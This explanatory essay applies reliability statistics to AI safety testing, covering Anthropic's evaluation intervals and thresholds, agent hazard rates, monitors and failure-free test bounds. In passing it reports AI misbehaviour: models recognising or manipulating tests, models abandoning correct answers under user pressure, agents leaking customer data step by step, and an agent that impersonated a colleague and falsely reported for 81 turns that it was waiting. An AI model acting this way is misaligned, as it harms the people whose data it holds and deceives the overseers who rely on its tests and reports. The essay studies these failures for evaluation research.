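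A small re-test is more useful for discovering that a model can do something at all, because one complete attack proves the ability exists, however many attempts fail. The April test had already proved this for Mythos Preview, so the May test would mainly matter to someone who needed to know how reliable the attack had become.

### How long a fault waits for the next test

A fault that begins shortly after one test has to wait almost a full interval for the next. If faults arise at random times and the tests are T months apart, the average wait is T/2. If each test finds the fault with probability c, regardless of what earlier tests missed, an average of (1 − c)/c tests will miss it first, and each miss adds another T months:

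mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1 − c)/c

When tests are six months apart and each finds 70% of faults, the mean delay is 3 + 2.6, or about 5.6 months. The table gives the mean delay in months for other values.

| Chance that a test finds the fault | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 17 |
| 10% | 28.5 | 57 |

Anthropic extended its interval on the grounds that teams in a hurry do worse tests. If each six-monthly test has a 70% chance of finding a problem, the formula shows that quarterly tests will still find it sooner on average unless haste lowers their chance below about 42%. A drop that large is possible, but Anthropic's explanation gave no figures for how much the quality had suffered.

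The formula underestimates how long faults last if the same test always misses the same faults. Suppose a set of tests finds 70% of faults every time and never finds the other 30%. If the tests are run every six months, the faults they can find last three months on average, while the rest last until a user, a monitor or a different test reveals them.

Even a delay of 5.6 months is long for a busy system. In the earlier full-release example, reviewers found the problem after 111 failures on average. At ten failures a day, the same system would fail about 1,700 times in 5.6 months. Scheduled testing is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring when a reviewer would recognise the failure. It is most useful for abilities and faults that ordinary sessions do not reveal.

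A real fault at Anthropic went unnoticed for about twice as long as the average in this example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that screen for biological weapons did not check some of the traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. San Juan 8 reports that about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models without this screening. Anthropic later searched the messages and found 1,197 potentially concerning conversations. Staff read the conversations that came from outside the company and were not tests of its defences, and reported no clearly concerning use that would have given significant help with a chemical or biological weapon.

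The assessment of February 2026 took place about nine months into this gap and treated the protection as active. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August assessment downgraded the February verdict. Repeating the tests of the model would not have exposed the problem, because the fault was in the software around the model. Someone would have had to send a forbidden question through the contractors' route and check whether the classifier stopped it. A re-evaluation therefore has to test the safeguards everywhere the company claims to use them.

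### Small steps and moving baselines

Repeated tests can also miss a large change that happens in small steps if they compare each model only with the one before. Suppose each release raises the chance of some harm by 5% relative to the previous release, and the developer investigates only increases of more than 10%. After 20 releases, the chance would be about 2.65 times its original level, and the developer would not have investigated any of the increases.

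Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the need for an extra assessment depended on how a new public model compared with the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.4, the comparison also includes models analysed elsewhere.

| Version | What prompts an extra assessment of a new public model | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | The last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment |
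| 3.1 (April 2026) | "Significantly more capable" | Models in the most recent Risk Report |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significantly more capable" | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in system cards |

A system card is the document that a company publishes when it releases a model. Under version 3.4, each system card that analyses these risks can raise the baseline. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and the developer regards a fourfold increase as significant. The fourth new model passes that limit if it is compared with the model in the last full assessment, because it has 5.1 times as much effective compute. But no model ever passes the limit if each is compared only with its predecessor, even though the tenth new model has 58 times the effective compute of the first one tested. The scheduled reports reduce this problem,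 because the developer has to judge the absolute level of risk in each one, as well as any change.

Developers face a similar choice when they estimate how much harm a model adds. They can compare the damage someone could do with the model to the damage that person could do with no AI at all (a pre-AI baseline) or with the models already available (a post-AI baseline). The post-AI baseline suits a decision about one release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every company reasons this way, each new model adds only a little risk and the total keeps rising.

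Anthropic allows such reasoning, which it calls "marginal risk analysis". It must still acknowledge in its reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If the argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

The definition of a threshold can also change. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research if it could achieve two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Version 3.1 replaced that historical rate with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to the research. Under version 3.4, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise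 be. Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of accelerating self-improvement, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change may be an improvement, but a finding of "not crossed" in February does not mean the same thing as one in August.

A fixed baseline would deal with much of this. The developer would keep one old version of the whole system and run it through every new round of tests alongside the current version. It could then report the change since the previous round and since the beginning. If it redefines a threshold, it can give the verdict under both the old and new definitions for a while.

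### Tests that fall behind

When development speeds up, more change happens between evaluations held at fixed intervals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six months of work brings as much change as a year did before.

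Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. In their simulations, testing can fail by underestimating the danger or by detecting too late that a model has crossed a threshold. They attribute both failures to uncertainty about how abilities will develop and to competition between companies.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research may be an example of such a delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it "plausible" that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. It had been getting harder for some time to rule out that such thresholds had been crossed. Anthropic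 noted in February 2026 that doing so now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A trigger based on a forecast can take effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas one based on testing a model cannot. However, it is only as reliable as the forecast, and the company making it may have commercial reasons to prefer a particular result.

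Repeating evaluations also gives models more chances to learn to recognise them, as in the CodeBot example, because test questions and descriptions of past evaluations can end up in training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. The policy also warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

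Testers can respond by changing the questions, but then they can't directly compare the results with earlier rounds. Suppose last year's version failed 2% of the old test and this year's fails 4% of a new one. The system may have become worse, or the new test may be harder. Running last year's version on the new test would help show which. If it also fails 4%, the new test is probably harder. This comparison works best if the new questions are equally unfamiliar to both versions and neither behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

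### Validity periods and limits on drift

Developers could also state in advance how long a result remains valid. Suppose a company accepts a cumulative hazard of 0.01, about a 1% chance of failure, before the next full evaluation. With a constant hazard of 0.0001 a day, the result is valid for 100 days. For the growing system, the period t has to satisfy

0.0001 × (t + t²/60) = 0.01

which gives about 53 days. To choose the period, the company has to assume how fast the hazard grows, although it is partly to find this out that it tests again. It could begin with a short period and lengthen it if several rounds give the same result.

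A limit on drift makes an evaluation result expire after a set amount of change rather than a set time. Anthropic formerly used such a limit for new models, set at a fourfold increase in effective compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed similar limits for models that learn during deployment. A developer could run a small set of tests every week and do a full evaluation when the results move too far from those of the last fully tested version. Ten runs are usually too few to distinguish real drift from chance, so the weekly tests would need more.

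The limit also has to apply to the part of the system that changes. If an agent's memory fills up while its weights stay fixed, a limit on weight changes would never be reached. For such an agent, the developer could let the evaluation result expire when the memory grows beyond the largest size tested. If that size was 20,000 tokens, the approval would end once a user's agent exceeded it, whether that took a week or a year.

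Expiry matters only if it has consequences. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company has followed its own procedures, but its rules on reports do not require it to withdraw a model when a report is late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would go further, and they would apply to Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block the model's training, internal use or commercial release if they considered the risk unacceptable.

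Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check between reports whether a system had passed a stated limit, without waiting for the company to announce it.

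## Whether the chance of failure rises, falls or stays level with use

A developer who forecasts the risk of a whole deployment from a test, or decides in advance how long the test result stays valid, has to assume something about how the chance of failure at each use changes over the deployment. A forecast that assumes a constant chance will be too low if the chance rises and too high if it falls.

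Statisticians often describe these possibilities with the Weibull distribution, in which the cumulative hazard after time t is

H(t) = (t/s)^k

The scale s sets how long the system typically lasts, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes with use. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. If a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first hour, its chance of failing within 100 hours depends almost entirely on k.

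| Shape k | Hazard | Cumulative hazard after 100 hours | Chance of failure within 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1 | Constant | 1.0 | 63% |
| 2 | Rises | 100 | Almost certain |

A test of the first hour alone could not show whether the chance of failure rises, falls or stays level with use, just as the first day could not distinguish the three systems described earlier. Researchers have studied which case applies to AI agents, mostly by looking at how the chance of failure changes during a run. They often count an unfinished task as a failure.

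### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest answer. He used data from METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, then

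chance of success at length t = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

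Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that an agent fails the task if it fails any of them. A constant hazard would then mean that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He presented it as a rough regularity, without a formal statistical comparison, and did not know whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

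People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, while a constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (The essay gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, but under a constant hazard the rate should be squared.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also points out that the human data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person's hazard were constant. An agent's curve could show this pattern too if some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

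### The case for a falling hazard

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve to each model, and the shape parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for all of them. A k below 1 means that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a larger scale parameter but a similar k, so their hazard rate was lower by about the same factor at every point in a task.

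The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a ten-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

If the hazard falls over time, a model succeeds more often on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but less often on short ones, because more of the failures come early. A developer who needs high reliability would therefore have to keep tasks much shorter than the half-life model suggests.

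Ord does not claim much precision for these figures. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The two curves differ most where failures are rare, which is the region that matters for safety. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". He had also expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one, given its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon, and was puzzled when it did not. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

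### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

Ord's earlier point about easy and hard tasks is the main objection to his later conclusion. Suppose half of the tasks an agent starts have a constant hazard of 0.01 an hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.10. Runs on the hard tasks fail sooner, so a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy ones.

| Hours | Runs still going | Share of these on easy tasks | Average hazard per hour |
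|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 5 | 78% | 61% | 0.045 |
| 10 | 64% | 71% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 48% | 86% | 0.023 |
| 40 | 34% | 97% | 0.012 |

After 20 hours, 82% of the runs on easy tasks have survived, compared with 14% of those on hard tasks. The average hazard has fallen from 0.055 to about 0.023, although no task has become safer. This selection effect can appear wherever an analyst averages over cases that differ in risk.

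The average is still useful to a supervisor who knows only that a run has lasted 20 hours without a failure, because survival is evidence that the task is easy. But if the supervisor knows the task is hard, the hazard is still 0.10 an hour, and the 20 hours are no reason to relax the checks.

Zhao shows that differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to explain the reported values. In simulated data with a constant hazard within each task and a wide spread of difficulty between tasks, fitting a single Weibull curve gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord cites for real agents. Zhao also proves that if each task's hazard is a common hazard multiplied by that task's difficulty, mixing tasks can lower the fitted shape but never raise it. Under that model, a fitted shape of 0.6 means that the shape within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling (a shape below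 1), constant (exactly 1) or rising (above 1).

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds at a task once will usually succeed at it again. If they are equally difficult, success on one run doesn't make success on the next any more likely. Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate k.

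Let Z be the difficulty of a task, so that a single run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs of the task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task that is equally difficult but 2^(1/k) times as long. The equality holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks, whatever the mix of difficulties. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, the length at which two runs both succeed half the time is 31 minutes if k is 0.6, 50 minutes if k is 1 and 71 minutes if k is 2. Testers can measure that length to tell the three cases apart, even though the ordinary success curve looks the same in all of them.

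Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, which record the result of every run. No model's hazard clearly fell within tasks. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a fall, which is weaker than evidence that there was none. For the five most capable models in the earlier release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the data pointed to a rising hazard. Zhao estimated k at 2.3 to 4.1 for these models using pairs of runs from different batches, and all five 95% intervals excluded 1.

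The newer release's results are less consistent. With all the data, nine of the ten most capable models had intervals that pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten did, and the tasks with estimated times gave no clear result either. The smaller samples may partly explain this, but the median estimates also moved closer to a constant hazard.

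All these results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, the runs agree more often and k looks too high. Zhao used runs from different batches to reduce this problem, but a fault that affects several batches would still cause it. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Random errors in the human times would make k look too low and hide a rising hazard.

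The hardest assumption to defend is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. A k above 1 could mean that mistakes compound during a run. It could also mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents, even if the hazard within each run is constant. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each, and deliberately inserting errors to see how the agent responds.

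Until someone does this, Ord's revision lacks its main evidence, because a mixture of tasks would produce a falling curve anyway. This does not restore the half-life model, because its fit to the same curve is no better evidence about single tasks. A rising hazard within tasks is the most interesting possibility for safety, but it depends on the assumptions above.

### Measuring the hazard turn by turn

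Other researchers avoid comparing tasks of different lengths by recording when each conversation goes wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *TIME-TO-INCONSISTENCY*, gave nine models questions from academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. The researchers counted the first wrong answer as the failure. The data cover 36,951 turns.

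The model was much more likely to give up its correct answer when the content of a user's message differed sharply from the message before. For GPT-4o, a one-unit rise in the measure of change multiplied the hazard of this failure by about 4.7. A test that averages over all conversations would not show this difference.

Li and colleagues also report that change accumulated over a whole conversation protects against failure, and suggest that models adapt to it. Their results are inconsistent on this point. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change lasted a median of 4.2 turns, while low-risk conversations typically lasted almost to the end. Accumulated change also grows with every turn. If the analysis adds it up only until the failure, longer conversations would tend to have higher totals, and accumulated change would look protective even if it had no effect.

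The paper describes the risk of failure as accelerating, but the evidence for this is indirect and doesn't give the hazard at each turn. Statistical tests showed that the effect of an abrupt change varies from turn to turn, which can happen whether the underlying hazard rises or falls. A model of time to failure also predicted the results better than one that assumes a fixed effect on the hazard.

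The measurements are more useful for deciding when to intervene. If S(t) is the predicted chance that a conversation gets past turn t without a wrong answer, the chance of a failure in the next two turns, given none so far, is

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

Li and colleagues raised an alert when this exceeded a threshold. They tested the method on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed. It flagged 76% of those 88 before the failure, with a median warning of two turns, and also flagged 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A simpler rule based only on changes in the messages flagged 62% of the conversations that failed and 32% of those that did not.

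About 87% of the flagged conversations in this test failed, but so did most of the conversations overall. Failures are rarer in ordinary use, so a much larger share of the alerts would be false there, as with the memory monitor. The researchers calculated the alerts after the conversations had finished, so they could not see whether an intervention would have prevented the wrong answer.

### Steps towards a data leak

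Agents can do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. In an example from *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), an agent reads customer emails, saves the details to a file and then sends the team a summary that includes the raw customer data. The study estimates how the risk of such an outcome changes as the agent works.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps. They assigned every step one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other in one step. These chances define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

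An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. At the elevated and critical levels the chance was 7%, and no agent went straight from safe to a violation. For an agent that starts at the safe level, these figures imply a hazard of zero on the first step, 5% on the second and about 9% on the fifth and sixth. The hazard then slowly falls towards 7%. A test of only the first step or two would miss most of the risk, even though the chances of moving between levels never change.

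Within five steps, 46% of agents at the mild level would commit a violation, compared with about 30% of those at the critical level. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this difference to the mix of tasks. Mild states occurred mostly in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states also occurred in technical tasks, where hardly any did. Within each kind of task, risk rose with the level.

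| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Fixing code | 67 | 3% |

The same mixture probably contributes to the late fall in the overall hazard, since the runs that survive longest are increasingly technical ones.

The abstract of *SAFETYDRIFT* warns that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from the model's assumptions that an agent's exposure to data and tools never decreases, that the agent can never leave the violated state, and that it always has some chance of moving closer to that state. Any process with these properties reaches a violation if it runs forever. Real runs stop when the agent finishes, which can happen before a violation, so the study treats the risk within a few steps as the practical measure.

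The violation rates are probably also too high. The software that assigned the levels could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. If a communication task required the agent to read such data and then write to someone, the software would count a violation even if the agent had removed the private details. The sharp contrast between kinds of task is therefore partly due to what the tasks required.

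Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that predicts violations using a separate chain for each kind of task. In 72 held-out runs, it flagged 94.7% of those with a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and 11.8% of those without one. They labelled these runs with the same method, so the figures measure how well the monitor predicts the labels.

### Whether agents recover from errors

In Ord's half-life model, every mistake is fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can make a mistake, carry on and perhaps correct it. In the paper's illustrative example, a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing, but it may also become clean again.

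If an agent never recovers, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 64% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers to show how the model works, so they are not measurements of any agent.

Under the same model, a short test can mislead a developer who runs the agent for ten steps and extrapolates to 100 by assuming a constant hazard.

| Chance of recovery at each step | Survival after 10 steps | Constant-hazard forecast for 100 steps | Survival after 100 steps in the model |
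|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 57% | 11% |
| 25% | 96.8% | 72% | 64% |

After ten steps, the agent that can recover from errors looks similar to the one that can't. Without recovery, the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step starts at zero, because every run begins without errors, and climbs towards 3% as more of the surviving runs carry an error. With recovery, it levels off at about 0.5%. Better recovery lowers the risk and makes the short test a better guide to longer runs, because the chance of failure settles sooner.

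Some evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its history. In another study, GPT-4's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose where to put the errors. A failed edit may only show that the task is hard, which is the selection effect.

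Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the runs where they could measure its timing, the error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. In 34, the agents responded in some way, such as by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

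An error can persist for many turns. In an example that Wang and colleagues take from another collection, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

These findings cannot provide the recovery rate that the model needs, because the study covered only failed runs. A run in which the agents corrected every serious error would normally have succeeded and been left out. An AI model also annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The study does indicate which kinds of recovery would help. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in something like the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have made the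 same error again after its state was restored.

### From a single run to months of use

None of these studies followed a deployment over months. Ord and Zhao measure time in minutes of human work, Li and colleagues in turns, and the studies of agents in steps. The closest evidence is the rise in violation rates in the experiments with persistent memory, but these only simulated long use.

How the hazard changes during a run can still affect a deployment's risk if the runs get longer or shorter. Suppose a company uses an agent for 1,000 one-hour runs a month, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing some harm. It then gives the agent longer assignments, so the same 1,000 hours are split into 250 four-hour runs. The table shows the monthly risk if nothing carries over from one run to the next and the first hour of a four-hour run is as risky as a one-hour run.

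| Hazard within a run | Monthly risk with one-hour runs | Monthly risk with four-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.6 | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 9.5% | 33% |

If the hazard rises within runs, a developer could reduce the risk by dividing the work into shorter runs, provided the agent does not carry its errors over in its notes. If the hazard falls, dividing the work would increase the risk. A developer who counts only hours of use would expect no change in either case. Developers who plan to let agents work for longer therefore have a reason to run Zhao's proposed experiment on their own tasks.

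The selection effect can also operate over months. Suppose half of a company's customers have a hazard of 0.01 a month and half 0.10, perhaps because the second group has connected the agent to more tools. Suppose also that each customer leaves after the first failure. After 20 months, the average hazard among the remaining customers will have fallen to 0.023 a month. The company might think that its system has become safer and expect the same low rate from new customers, whose average would start at 0.055. If customers instead repaired the fault and stayed, the average would remain at 0.055. To avoid this mistake, the company can keep a record of the customers who left and calculate the hazard separately for customers with similar tools and tasks.

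## How much a test without failures can show about a long deployment

Even if the chance of failure doesn't change with use, the developer has to estimate it. A test with no failures, the best possible result, shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Like uses in a deployment, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure in each. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any p that would have made this result very unlikely. By convention, that means a chance below 5%, so the highest p that remains possible satisfies

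(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To keep the risk of any failure over a million uses under 1%, the failure rate per use can be at most about one in 100 million. Showing this takes about 300 million trials without a failure, or 300 times the number of uses in the deployment. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 470 million trials to make the same claim.

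Drug researchers apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial. It gives an upper bound rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this bound can make an effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests. If an automated judge detects only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no reported failures support an upper bound of two failures per thousand instead of one.

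Similar trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 30 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The 3,000 trials then contain only 100 independent results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for a related problem, dependence between successive runs, by adding a second unknown for the chance that a run fails when the previous one failed.

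### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate. Even the target of one failure in a billion hours, which is ten times less strict, would take three billion failure-free hours to show by the rule of three, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

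Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program failed on a given input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

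Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. Common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An AI developer who repeatedly tests a model and patches its failures can expect the same slowdown if the model's failures also range from common to very rare.

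The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Their formula for the required number of clean miles is the rule of three before the approximation, with C for the confidence level and R for the chance of getting through one mile safely:

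n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries. Test driving can therefore establish how often a car causes common harms, but not rarer, more serious ones.

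These calculations assume that the vehicle, the roads and the way people use the vehicle never change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a mailing-list reply to a critic of the RAND report, Strigini agrees that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a developer has too little evidence to support a claim even under these assumptions, the claim will not be easier to support when conditions change.

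### What a clean period predicts

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but not the probability that the next period will also have no failures. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that represents their beliefs before the test. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results.

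Littlewood and Strigini begin with an assessor who has no idea of the rate, λ, and considers every value equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). At a given rate, the system survives another t hours with probability exp(−λt), and averaging over all rates gives

chance of t more clean hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a year without a failure gives only even odds of another clean year. The chance that a second period will be clean is 91% if it is a tenth as long as the first and 9% if it is ten times as long. For a 99% chance of a million uses without a failure, the assessor would need 99 million clean trials. Under the rule of three, the assessor would need about three times as many, because that rule is used here to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, while the Bayesian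 figure is an average over the possible rates.

A developer can use this result to plan a staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stretch of safe operation supports a cautious prediction for the next. If each stage adds a tenth to the total operation so far, the flat prior gives a 91% chance that the stage will pass without a failure. Staging doesn't improve the chance of completing the whole deployment without a failure, but it lets the developer stop if a stage goes wrong.

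### What prior knowledge can add

A flat prior treats every failure rate as equally plausible, which few people who test a system believe. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic". But with a more confident prior, the conclusion can come almost entirely from the prior rather than the test. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, after a 1,000-hour test without failures. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

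Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method for assessors who can justify only part of a prior. An assessor might say, "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in a billion", without claiming to know how the other 10% is distributed. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. For a test without failures, that puts the remaining 10% on rates just above the limit that the assessor wants to prove, since those are the hardest unacceptable rates for a test to expose. If ε is the rate in the prior statement and p is the limit, n clean trials change the odds as follows:

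odds after the test = odds before the test × exp((p − ε)n)

The table applies this to the million-use deployment. The limit p is one in 100 million, ε is one in a billion, and the assessor wants 95% confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most one in a billion | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

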